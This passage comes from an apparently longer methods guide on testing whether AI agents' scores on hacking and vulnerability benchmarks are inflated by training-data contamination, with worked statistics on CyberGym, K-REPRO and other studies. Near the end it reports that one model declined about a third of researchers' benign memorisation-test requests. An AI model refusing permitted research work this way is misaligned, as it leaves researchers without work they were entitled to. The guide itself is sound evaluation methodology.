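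Technical faults matter more when a challenge can't be rerun. On the older set, 30% of failed attempts ended because a program stalled, for instance while waiting for input, and another 45% because the agent reached the $3 limit. A tester can fix a stall and rerun an archived challenge, but at a live event they may not notice the stall until the servers have closed.

To make later runs possible, a tester should do the following:

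1. Try out the whole system on old challenges before the event.
2. Agree with the organisers on what to save, ideally the server code as well as the files that players download.
3. Record the start time, the rules, the exact model version and every agent's full log.
4. Save the final scoreboard and the number of teams that solved each challenge.
5. Rebuild the challenges offline, confirm that a known solution still works, and keep that solution away from the agent.
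6. Repeat the runs with the same model version and no web search, and report them separately from the live result.

A new challenge can still rely on a known technique. Macaulay and colleagues note that easy and medium cryptography challenges mostly use well-known attacks, which models recognise and adapt. Reusing a whole challenge is worse, because its solution may be in the training data even though the competition is new. Before counting a challenge as new, the tester should search for its text, files and main technique. Tang and colleagues reduced the risk of reuse by having every challenge written for their event.

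### Human scores when the humans use AI

Many human teams at live events now use AI, so their results are not a clean baseline for unaided human performance. Hack The Box, a training company, reports in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* that its 2026 business competition had 93 agent accounts and that 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one. Players can also use AI without an agent account. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team spent about $8,000 on model use at a European event in October 2025. The agent that reached second place in Tang and colleagues' study was also competing against people who had an AI assistant.

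Scores have changed along with the tools. At Hack The Box's event, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. AI is an obvious possible cause, but the challenges, the teams and their preparation changed too. Pogorelec (2026) stresses in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the data can't separate these causes. Outperforming 90% of teams may therefore mean something quite different in 2026 than it did in 2023.

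Hack The Box's NeuroGrid event in November 2025 allowed a more direct comparison, because teams with and without AI faced the same challenges. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, or 1.69 times among the top 5%. But the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Organisers are also changing the challenges. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), OtterSec complains that a model released the day before an event can solve a challenge that took months to write, and offers money for competitions that try other formats. RITSEC's organisers wrote a few challenges specifically to defeat AI. At Insomni'hack, a team using AI solved 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved about eight gigabytes of data handed out in person, a video game on a physical console and persuading the organisers face to face. Before looking at the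 scores, a tester should exclude challenges that an agent has no means of attempting.

A comparison between old and new challenges is harder to interpret when the new ones are designed to resist AI. A model may do worse on the 2026 challenges than on those from 2022 because the designers tried to make the newer ones hard for AI, even if the model has memorised nothing from 2022.

Matching old and new challenges by human solve rate doesn't fully correct for differences in difficulty, because some teams now use AI. Suppose 10% of teams would solve a new challenge unaided, but 30% solve it with AI. A tester who matches it with an old challenge that 30% of unaided teams solved has chosen an easier task. The model will probably do better on the old task, and the difference will look like contamination. Results from a division without AI, such as UMassCTF's, would give a better match if the players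 who choose it are similar to the rest and follow the rules. KalmarCTF tried a scoreboard for teams that declared they used little AI, but sylvie points out in *ritsec 2026* that it carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to join it.

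## Testing whether scores differ before and after the cutoff

Once every task is dated, the tester can compare the model's success rates on the older and newer tasks. A lower rate on the newer tasks may come from contamination, from harder tasks, or from chance, since each group is only a sample of the tasks the tester could have used. Of these three explanations, statistical tests address only chance. The tester can also use them to work out how large an effect the comparison could have missed, which is often large in hacking tests because few tasks are newer than the model's training data.

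Two comparisons on 2025-era models include enough data to check their results. Wang and colleagues split CyberGym's 1,507 bugs by date for four models, and Pu and colleagues did the same with K-REPRO's 100 Linux kernel bugs for two models. Neither group found a significant difference between scores before and after the cutoff, and both took this as a sign that contamination had little effect.

### The basic calculation

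GPT-4.1's results on CyberGym serve as the example here.

1. *Split the tasks by date.* For GPT-4.1, 1,365 tasks predate the cutoff and 142 follow it.
2. *Calculate both success rates.* The model solved x₁ = 133 of the n₁ = 1,365 older tasks and x₂ = 8 of the n₂ = 142 newer ones, so p₁ = 9.7% and p₂ = 5.6%.
3. *Subtract.* The difference is d = p₁ − p₂ = 4.1 percentage points.
4. *Estimate the noise.* The standard error is the amount by which the difference would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. Here SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = 2.1 points.
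5. *Give a 95% confidence interval.* This is a range from a method that should capture the true difference in 95% of studies. The simplest version is d ± 1.96 × SE, which runs from 0.0 to 8.2 points.
6. *Test the difference.* The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this extreme if the true success rate were the same in both groups. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

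A task without a reliable date belongs in neither group. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of authorised attacks on computer systems, puts flaws with no CVE entry in the same group as those disclosed after the cutoff. A flaw can be old and widely discussed without a CVE entry, so this group may include flaws described in the model's training data.

Step 6 usually means one of two tests. The two-proportion test assumes that both groups share one success rate, estimates it as p₀ = (x₁ + x₂)/(n₁ + n₂), and divides the difference by the standard error that this implies:

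z = d / √(p₀(1 − p₀)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

For GPT-4.1, z is 1.60, which gives a p-value of 0.11.

Fisher's exact test counts possibilities instead. GPT-4.1 solved S = 141 of the N = 1,507 tasks. If dates made no difference, these successes would be scattered at random, and the probability that exactly k of them fell among the newer tasks would be

C(S, k) × C(N − S, n₂ − k) / C(N, n₂)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. On average, about 13 successes would fall there, and the model had 8. Adding up the probabilities of every count that is no more likely than 8 gives a p-value of 0.13.

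Fisher's test is valid for samples of any size, according to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 2 Proportions*, while the two-proportion test uses an approximation that needs large samples. But Fisher's test can miss real differences. According to NIST, it may be too conservative unless the row and column totals are all fixed, and a tester fixes only the number of tasks in each group, not the number of successes.

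### A better interval for small groups

The simple interval for GPT-4.1 just excludes zero, which would normally mean a significant difference, but neither test shows one. The interval is unreliable here because its estimate of the noise in the newer group is based on only eight successes.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the simple formula for language model tests in general. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that the formula makes error bars too narrow on small tests. In its simulations of a single score on 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model solves all of the tasks or none, because the interval then has no width.

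One of the better methods they mention is Newcombe's. It first finds a Wilson interval, from l to u, for each success rate, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It then combines them:

- lower limit: d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)
- upper limit: d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For GPT-4.1, this method gives a range of −1.2 to 7.3 points, which agrees with the tests. A tester with fewer than a few hundred newer tasks should use it or the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues prefer.

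### CyberGym's four models

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models but compared results on older and newer tasks only for the four with more than 50 newer tasks. The intervals below were calculated from their counts using Newcombe's method. A positive difference means the model did better on older tasks.

| Model | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Difference, in points | 95% interval | Fisher's p-value | Two-proportion p-value |
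|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169/1,419 (11.9%) | 11/88 (12.5%) | −0.6 | −9.2 to 5.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133/1,365 (9.7%) | 8/142 (5.6%) | 4.1 | −1.2 to 7.3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108/1,394 (7.7%) | 9/113 (8.0%) | −0.2 | −6.8 to 3.8 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 33/1,365 (2.4%) | 4/142 (2.8%) | −0.4 | −4.7 to 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The researchers argue that contamination had limited impact. None of the score differences is significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on newer tasks. The older and newer tasks also need inputs of similar length to trigger the bug, and length is a reasonable guide to difficulty, since agents succeed less often when the input is long. The researchers also argue that reproducing a bug takes complex reasoning that isn't available in public training data, and they cite the low scores of all the models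 as evidence.

The low scores are weak evidence against contamination, because a model that solves one task in ten could still have solved many of those from memory. GPT-4.1 solved 133 of the older tasks, but would have solved about 77 at its success rate on the newer ones. Its success rate fell by 42% in relative terms, which would be a serious distortion if contamination caused it.

Significance tests also assume "no difference" by default, which can make a result look more reassuring than it is. The Bayesian method estimates the probability that the newer success rate is lower. It draws each rate from a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. For GPT-4.1, the older rate is higher in about 94% of draws.

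But that p-value is for GPT-4.1 alone, which had the largest drop of the four models. If dates made no difference and the four tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.11 or less about 37% of the time. A tester who checks several models should correct for this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, offers Holm's method, which starts by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so GPT-4.1's p-value rises from 0.11 to 0.44.

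Another result in the study counts against contamination. In a harder version of the test, the agent gets the code without a description of the bug, so remembering the bug should be especially useful. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the bugs this way, and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142). But five successes are too few to be conclusive.

GPT-4.1's drop may well be due to chance, but the study is too small to rule out a large effect. With 142 newer tasks, the two-proportion test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the true rate fell by two thirds, from 9.7% to about 3.3%. If the true rate had fallen to 5.6%, the test would have missed the drop about two times in three.

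### K-REPRO's 100 kernel bugs

Pu and colleagues dated the bugs by their fixes and gave their agent no internet access while it tried to trigger each one.

| Model | Older bugs | Newer bugs | Difference, in points | 95% interval | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning setting | 34/58 (58.6%) | 22/42 (52.4%) | 6.2 | −12.9 to 25.0 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium setting | 28/58 (48.3%) | 19/42 (45.2%) | 3.0 | −16.2 to 21.9 | 0.84 |

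Before comparing the scores, they checked that neither group of bugs was obviously harder. Race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen with unlucky timing, are much harder to trigger. The stronger model succeeded on 29% of them and 64% of the others. Race conditions made up 24.1% of the older bugs and 23.8% of the newer ones, so they can't explain or hide a gap in the scores. Out-of-bounds bugs, which are easier than the other main type, also made up similar shares of the two groups (15.5% and 17.5%).

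If the models had memorised exploits, their first-attempt successes might also be concentrated among the older bugs. The stronger model triggered six bugs with its first program, and three of them were newer than the cutoff. The other model triggered ten, of which three were newer. Newer bugs make up 42% of the set, so neither result suggests much memorisation, though both samples are tiny.

Pu and colleagues conclude that success is not sensitive to the cutoff date. The balance checks make this a better comparison than most, but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. The data are compatible with the stronger model doing anywhere from 25 points better to 13 points worse on older bugs.

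### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. The smallest difference that a comparison can detect with that power is roughly

δ = 2.8 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. For K-REPRO, with success rates near 50% and groups of 58 and 42, δ is about 28 points. It could reliably detect a fall from 64% to 36%, but a fall from 55% to 45% would usually have gone unnoticed.

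Turned around, the formula gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

For a fall from 50% to 40%, this comes to 0.49 × 7.85 / 0.01, or 385 tasks per group. Using the pooled success rate for the test raises this to 388, so about 390 is a sensible target. Detecting a fall to 30% takes only about 90 tasks per group, while detecting a fall to 45% takes about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Confirming a gap as small as K-REPRO's 6 points would take about 1,000 per group.

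Adding older tasks helps little when there are few newer ones. In the GPT-4.1 comparison, the newer group accounts for 85% of the squared standard error, although it contains less than a tenth of the tasks. Detecting a fall from 9.7% to 5.6% with 80% power would take about 460 newer tasks. For a model that solves half the tasks, the smallest drop that 142 newer tasks could reliably detect is about 12 points, even with unlimited older tasks.

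Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when they answer the same questions. This cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, so a tester needs fewer questions. The method doesn't work for comparing one model's scores on tasks from before and after its cutoff, because the two sets of tasks are different.

### Showing that a difference is small

A large p-value doesn't show that contamination is absent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for anyone who wants to show that an effect is negligible:

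1. Choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and justify the choice before seeing the scores.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference above that bound.
3. Test whether they also rule out one below the negative of the bound.
4. Conclude that the groups are practically equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% error rate.

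With bounds of ±5 points, three of CyberGym's four models fail:

| Model | 90% interval, in points | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −7.7 to 4.3 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.2 to 6.9 | No |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −5.6 to 3.3 | No |
| o4-mini | −3.8 to 1.3 | Yes |

o4-mini's pass is not evidence that it didn't rely on memory, because it solved only 2.4% of the older tasks. Even if it had solved those from memory and could solve no newer tasks, its score would have dropped by only 2.4 points, which is within the five-point bound. For models with low scores, the bound should therefore depend on the score.

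Contamination should only raise the score on older tasks, so a tester checking only for contamination can drop the lower bound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then pass with an upper bound of 5 points. But if the bound is a quarter of each model's success rate on older tasks, all four models fail. K-REPRO's stronger model has a 90% interval of −10 to 22 points, so it would pass only with bounds too wide to be useful.

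Showing that two scores are equivalent takes at least as many tasks as finding a difference. If a model solves half the tasks in both groups, showing with 80% power that the scores differ by less than 10 percentage points takes about 430 tasks per group.

### Repeated runs

An agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. When Pu and colleagues repeated the stronger model's run under identical settings, its total fell from 56 to 52. The model succeeded on eleven bugs only in the first run and on seven only in the second, so 18 of the 100 results changed. This 4-point drop is not much smaller than the 6-point gap between older and newer bugs.

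Repeating each task reduces this kind of noise but leaves the noise from the choice of tasks. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of a score is (V + σ²/K)/n, where V is the variance between tasks, σ² the average variance between runs of the same task, K the number of runs per task and n the number of tasks. Two runs of a task that succeeds with probability q disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so 18% disagreement means σ² is about 0.09. The total variance at a success rate near 50% is about 0.25, which leaves about 0.16 for V.

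For K-REPRO, running every bug twice would therefore lower the smallest detectable difference from 28 points to about 26, and running every bug five times would lower it to about 24. No number of runs could lower it below about 23. New tasks help more than extra runs, but extra runs are worthwhile when a tester has run out of new tasks.

The tester should average the runs of each task and treat that average as a single result. Counting every run as a separate task makes the sample look larger than it is. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on all 20 Windows tasks in KEX-bench, their test of kernel exploits, with a reference exploit supplied. It averaged 24%. An interval based only on the variation between runs goes from 17% to 31%. One that also allows for the choice of tasks is more than twice as wide, from 9% to 41%. A before-and-after comparison needs the second kind, because its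 conclusion is supposed to apply to old and new vulnerabilities in general.

A different measure counts a task as solved if any run solved it. By this measure, K-REPRO's stronger model solved 63 bugs over the two runs. A tester who uses this measure has to run the tasks from before and after the cutoff the same number of times.

### Tasks from the same project

Tasks from one software project tend to resemble each other, since an agent that copes with a project's file format can probably handle several of its bugs. The standard formulas treat every task as independent and so overstate the evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives a common correction, the design effect:

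1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of tasks per project and ρ measures how similar results are within a project, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If CyberGym's 142 newer tasks came from projects with five tasks each and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.4 and the tasks would provide about as much information as 101 independent tasks.

CyberGym's tasks are spread unevenly across 188 projects. The average is eight tasks per project, but ten projects supply 37.6% of the tasks, and large groups of tasks from the same project add more to the error than this average suggests. Wang and colleagues recalculated the overall scores with every project counted equally, and their conclusions held. They report this check for their comparisons of models and agents, but not for the date split.

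The tester can estimate the effect of grouping from the results instead of guessing ρ. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of tasks in the same group. The term is positive when the two tasks tend to succeed or fail together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this tripled the standard error. For a date split, a simple alternative is to redraw whole projects at random many times and recalculate the difference in scores each time. This also accounts for projects with tasks on both sides of the cutoff.

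Both methods need many projects. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered errors, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow on small tests. K-REPRO's bugs all come from one project, the Linux kernel, and 84 are in its networking code. The stronger model's success rate was similar in the two main networking groups (56% and 53%), so clustering at that level was probably mild.

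### Why pooling models doesn't add tasks

Combining the results of several models gives more results on newer tasks, but many of them can come from the same few CVEs. Across Jang and colleagues' combinations of model and agent program, 16 results in each setting came from CVEs published after the model's cutoff. These results covered only three distinct CVEs, and 13 of the 16 were for Windows tasks, which were harder. The researchers decline to give a combined before-and-after rate because it would count the same CVEs repeatedly and mix up the effect of age with the effects of platform and difficulty.

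The same problem would arise on CyberGym, where the four models have a combined 485 results on newer tasks. The four splits use the same bugs and dates, so every bug that is new to the model with the latest cutoff is also new to the other three. The 485 results come from 142 bugs, 88 of which count four times. If those 88 happen to be hard, all four models will appear to do worse on tasks newer than their cutoffs.

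Pooling the four models' results also exaggerates the decline, because the best model makes up less of the newer results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the latest cutoff, so it accounts for 26% of the results on older tasks but only 18% of those on newer ones. The pooled success rate fell from 8.0% on older tasks to 6.6% on newer ones. If each model had kept the same success rate on newer tasks, the pooled rate would still have fallen to 7.5%, so the change in mix accounts for about a third of the decline.

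Testing more models can help if the analysis accounts for which results share a task. The tester can compare each model's scores on older and newer tasks, average the differences across models, and estimate the error by resampling whole tasks or projects, keeping all models' results on each one together. Averaging reduces the noise from individual runs and models, but the number of distinct newer tasks still limits how small a difference the comparison can detect.

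### Scores near 0% or 100%

Contamination is hardest to detect when a model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks. A weak model may remember a description of the bug but lack the skill to turn it into an attack, while a strong model would have solved most of the older tasks without any memory of them.

Suppose that contamination multiplies a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 1.5. The size of the gap, and the number of tasks needed to detect it with 80% power, then depend heavily on how well the model does on new tasks:

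| Success rate on new tasks | Success rate on old tasks | Gap, in points | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 1.0 | about 4,000 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | about 910 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | about 385 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | about 1,260 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | about 6,000 |

o4-mini scored 2.4%, near the bottom. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation, so its score partly reflects behavior unrelated to the age of a bug. KEX-bench's Windows tasks were harder still. Jang and colleagues recorded 3 successes in 220 results without a reference exploit. Even if the results had been split evenly before and after the cutoff, with all three successes on one side, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about 0.25.

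Newer models have the opposite problem, as their scores can be too close to the ceiling to show large differences in skill. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on all of CyberGym's tasks in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The security company depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the main version of the test is now saturated, and that this can happen well below 100% because some of the remaining failures don't reflect a lack of ability. CyberGym has faulty tasks, which lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. According to Epoch AI, many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which obscured how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

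A tester can often move the scores back toward the middle by changing how much help the agent gets or what it has to do. CyberGym has four levels of help, from the code alone to the code with a description of the vulnerability, a crash report and the fix. The tester can give a weak model more help, and can withhold the description from a strong one or ask it to build a full exploit instead of causing a crash. The tester should choose the change using a separate set of trial tasks before running the comparison, and has to apply it equally to older and newer tasks.

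## Explaining a difference between old and new tasks

If a model does worse on new tasks by more than chance would explain, contamination is only one possible cause. The results on LiveCVEBench show how hard it is to tell the causes apart. Luo and colleagues ran ten models with four agent programs on its 190 tasks, in which an agent must repair a flaw, not exploit one. Every pairing of model and agent program except Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Terminus-2 did worse on CVEs published after the model's release than on earlier ones.

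Luo and colleagues suspect two causes. The models may have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, and the vulnerabilities themselves are changing. For example, about 10% of LiveCVEBench's tasks relate to AI software, a category that earlier tests lack.

The agents' logs suggest that the difference came instead from familiarity with the code. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average for CVEs from before its release, and at step 10.3 for later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex was editing the right code by step 6 on one older flaw. On a newer one, it explored for 34 steps and ran out of time while struggling to set up its testing tools.

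A late first edit is ambiguous, because an agent also needs longer when the project is bigger or the bug is more obscure. Nearly all the pairings did worse on the newer tasks, but this matters less than it seems, because they all attempted the same 190 tasks and the newer ones may just be harder.

Contamination probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.1-Codex's drop. Pu and colleagues used a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for the GPT-5.1 Codex models in their kernel study, and LiveCVEBench's CVEs all date from May 2025 or later. If that cutoff is right, tasks from both before and after the model's release are new to it. The model could have seen a solution only if the fix was public at least seven months before the CVE entry, or if its post-training used later data.

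### Three things a model may remember

A model can remember the solution to a task, the vulnerability, or just the software project. Each calls for a different check:

| What the model remembers | How it helps | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | The agent repeats a published exploit or submits a known flag | Change a detail that the solution depends on, such as a file path or the flag, and see whether the agent still uses the original |
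| The vulnerability | The agent goes straight to the flawed function | Give the agent a full description of the flaw in every task and see whether the gap shrinks |
| The software project | The agent finds its way around the code faster | Compare old and new flaws from the same projects |

Remembering the solution or the vulnerability counts as contamination, but knowing the project does not, because that knowledge helps just as much with unpublished flaws. Someone using the model to attack popular software would have the same advantage. If familiarity with the project explains why the model scores higher on older tasks, that score may be a fair estimate for well-known software but too high for obscure or very new software.

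Familiarity with a project's code doesn't by itself explain a drop at a particular date, though, because most of a mature project's code is the same a month after a model's cutoff as a month before. For familiarity to explain the drop, the newer tasks would have to come from projects the model knows less well, or from recently written code. Comparing old and new flaws within the same projects would settle this, but LiveCVEBench's 190 tasks come from 153 projects, which means few projects have both.

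Some evidence suggests that having seen a project helps. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) tested whether models can spot vulnerable methods (short, named blocks of code) in Java programs, which is detection rather than attack. They trained four small models on part of their data and tested them on the rest. One model, UniXcoder, had an F1 score of 0.446 when the same projects could appear in both parts, but only 0.298 when they couldn't. The other three models' scores fell too. Some of this advantage probably comes from near-identical methods within a project, and having seen one of those is closer to having seen the answer.

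For large models, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, provide more direct evidence, although their test covers ordinary programming and not security. Agents worked through requests based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Nearly all the original changes were older than the models' cutoffs, so the researchers couldn't compare old tasks with new ones. They tested the models' memory instead:

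1. They took a block of code that the project's developers had changed, showed the model the first 40% and asked for the rest.
2. They counted the block as remembered if the model's version was at least 90% similar to the original.
3. They repeated this with other code from the same projects, some written before the model's cutoff and some after it. The later code shows how often a model can produce a near-copy by guessing.

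Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the blocks from the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 15.1% and Claude Opus 5 14.1%. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced at most 1.7%, about the same as for code written after their training cutoffs. The three Claude models also reproduced 9% to 15% of the other code from before their cutoffs, so they evidently memorized these projects in general rather than the benchmark's tasks in particular.

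This memory didn't clearly help the models. Opus 5.5 did 4.6 percentage points worse on the projects it remembered than on the rest, and Fable 5 did 7.2 points worse, while Opus 5 did 8.9 points better and Opus 4.8 10.6 points better. The confidence intervals for all four differences include zero. Opus 5.5 had reproduced 27 blocks exactly, but its own solutions to those requests contained only 20% of the same lines on average.

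These results don't rule out a large benefit, since the interval for Opus 5 extends to almost 22 points. Knowing a project may also matter more when an agent has to search the project for a flaw than when it has to add a feature from a written specification.

Someone testing hacking ability could use the same memory test on the fixes for old and new vulnerabilities. If the model can complete many of the old fixes and almost none of the new ones, that is direct evidence of contamination. If it can't complete the old fixes either, that is weaker evidence against contamination, because a model can remember a flaw without remembering the text of the fix. Some models also refuse such requests. Opus 5 declined about a third of Cuadron and Gupta's.

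### When older tasks give no clear advantage

If contamination were the main influence on scores, models should do better on flaws that were public before their cutoffs. Three security studies found no consistent advantage of this kind. Of these, only *PentestEval* tests attacks, using 12 mock systems with 208 vulnerabilities that have CVE entries and 83 weaknesses that don't, including weak passwords, faulty settings and one undisclosed flaw.

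The nine models found an average of 17% of the weaknesses without CVE entries, compared with 45% of all weaknesses across the 12 systems. This gap is weak evidence that the models had memorised the CVE catalogue during training, because they weren't working from memory. They wrote search plans, which a program carried out on the web. CVE entries are easy to find that way because they have a standard format and are in official databases, while information about the other weaknesses is scattered across blogs and forums.

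A public CVE entry is not always enough for a model to find a flaw. One of the systems ran a reporting program called JimuReport, which has published flaws that let an attacker run commands. Most models looked only for flaws in the framework it was built on and missed the ones in JimuReport.

*PentestEval* also compares vulnerabilities from before and after the models' cutoffs, and reports that the models do not do consistently better on the older ones across the stages of an attack. That is plausible, because in the later stages every model is given the details of the vulnerability and has little to gain from remembering them. But the comparison counts vulnerabilities without CVE entries as new, whatever their age, so it could miss a real difference.

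For eight models, Szolnoki and Antal give F1 scores on a sample of 200 Java methods and on the part of it that is newer than each model's cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | All tasks | Post-cutoff tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| CodeLlama-13B | July 2023 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
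| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | September 2024 | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | 0.138 | 0.186 |

Six of the eight models did better on the post-cutoff tasks. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, but DeepSeek-v3 did worse in their figures. They suggest that the older vulnerabilities were harder.

The two sets may also contain different shares of vulnerable methods, which affects F1 even if the model is equally good at both. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 60% of vulnerable methods and raises a false alarm on 20% of the others has an F1 score of 0.44 if 15% of the methods are vulnerable and 0.55 if 25% are. Anyone comparing old and new detection tasks should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

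*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) also found slightly higher scores on newer vulnerabilities, though it tested triage (deciding which flaws to fix first) rather than hacking. Three older models answered questions about 192 CVEs from before all their cutoffs and 192 from after them, such as whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. The average F1 score was 0.393 on the older CVEs and 0.437 on the newer ones (p = 0.075).

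Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the training data held outdated and conflicting reports about the older flaws. For example, an early advisory may say that no exploit exists, while a later one says that attackers are exploiting the flaw. In their review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as a sign that the records differ between periods and as evidence against a simple memorisation explanation.

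Errors in the answer key could also explain the difference. CISA's data lists no exploitation for CVE-2019-2861, but a public archive has an exploit for it. A model that remembered the exploit could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

The result is weaker than the p-value suggests. The calculation treats 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, although they all rest on the same 384 CVEs. For one of the four questions, the researchers chose the correct answer themselves and put the relevant context in the prompt, so remembering the CVE would not have helped.

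The comparisons on CyberGym and K-REPRO found no significant gap between older and newer tasks, but this does not rule out contamination. If the older tasks are harder, or their answer key is worse, contamination could raise the older score just enough to offset the effect. A tester therefore needs to check for such differences between the tasks even when the two scores are the same.

### Other causes and how to check for them

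Scores on old and new tasks may differ because the newer bugs are of different types. In LiveCVEBench, the success rate across models varied by type of bug, from 10.8% on code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run their code, to 46.6% on flaws that let an attacker run operating system commands. In a test with only these two types, reducing the easier type's share from a half to a quarter would lower the score from 29% to 20% with no change in the models' ability.

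To check for this, a tester can compare old and new tasks within each type, then average the differences using the same weights for both periods. Luo and colleagues made a similar adjustment when comparing programming languages. They calculated the expected success rate for each language from its mix of vulnerability types, and the actual rates came within about 2.5 points. They don't report this adjustment for their date split, where it would have shown how much of the drop came from the changing mix.

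Tasks of the same type can still differ in difficulty, so the tester should also compare features such as project size and the length of the input that triggers the bug. The tester can also run a model for which all the tasks are new. If it also scores lower on the newer tasks, they are probably harder. This check would have been useful in the comparison of archived and live competition challenges, where the agents solved old challenges at more than twice the rate of new ones.

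Less detailed descriptions can also lower scores on newer tasks. A new CVE entry may be only a sentence or two long, while an older one may have gained details and links over time. If the tester writes task instructions from these entries, agents get more help with the older flaws.

Extra information can greatly increase the success rate. In *PentestEval*, a simple automated attacker completed 31% of its attacks, and 50% when the researchers replaced its list of possible weaknesses with the experts' list.

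To check whether the task descriptions contribute to the gap between old and new tasks, the tester can list what each one reveals, such as the file, the function or the input that triggers the flaw. Someone who doesn't know the dates can then rewrite all the descriptions to the same level of detail. The public CVE list is kept on GitHub with its history, so the tester can often recover an older entry as it first appeared. If the gap shrinks after the rewrite, the descriptions were part of the cause.

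The way tasks are selected can raise or lower scores. If a test favours flaws with a public exploit, the new flaws it includes will tend to be those whose exploits were published quickly. These may be the easiest flaws, which would raise the newer score, or the most important ones, which could be harder and so lower it.

To select old and new flaws on the same basis, a tester can use only information that was public within, say, 30 days of each flaw's CVE entry. Reporting how many old and new candidates dropped out at each stage also helps. If half of the old candidates became tasks but only a fifth of the new ones did, the groups are probably not comparable.

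By 2026, AI systems were finding many flaws that later received CVE entries, including all those in HoF-Bench. Such flaws may be easier for other models, since an AI has already found them. If so, a growing share of them would raise scores on new tasks and hide contamination. But human reviewers missed some of these flaws for years, and those may be harder to exploit.

Advisories often credit the finder, so the tester can label each flaw as found by AI, found by people or unknown, and repeat the comparison without the AI-found ones. The tester can also record which company's model found the flaw. A developer that finds a flaw with its own model knows about it before the public does, and its records of the search could end up in that model's later training. In that case, even the earliest public date would be too late. The tester can avoid this risk by leaving out flaws found by the tested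 model's developer.

### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

These checks cover only the causes that a tester thinks of. A stronger design is to compare two models on the same tasks, where the newer tasks could have been in one model's training data but not the other's. Anything else that makes the newer tasks harder should then affect both models, even if nobody has identified it.

The numbers here are invented. Model A has a training cutoff of June 2025 and model B a cutoff of December 2025. Both attempt tasks from the two halves of 2025:

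| | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
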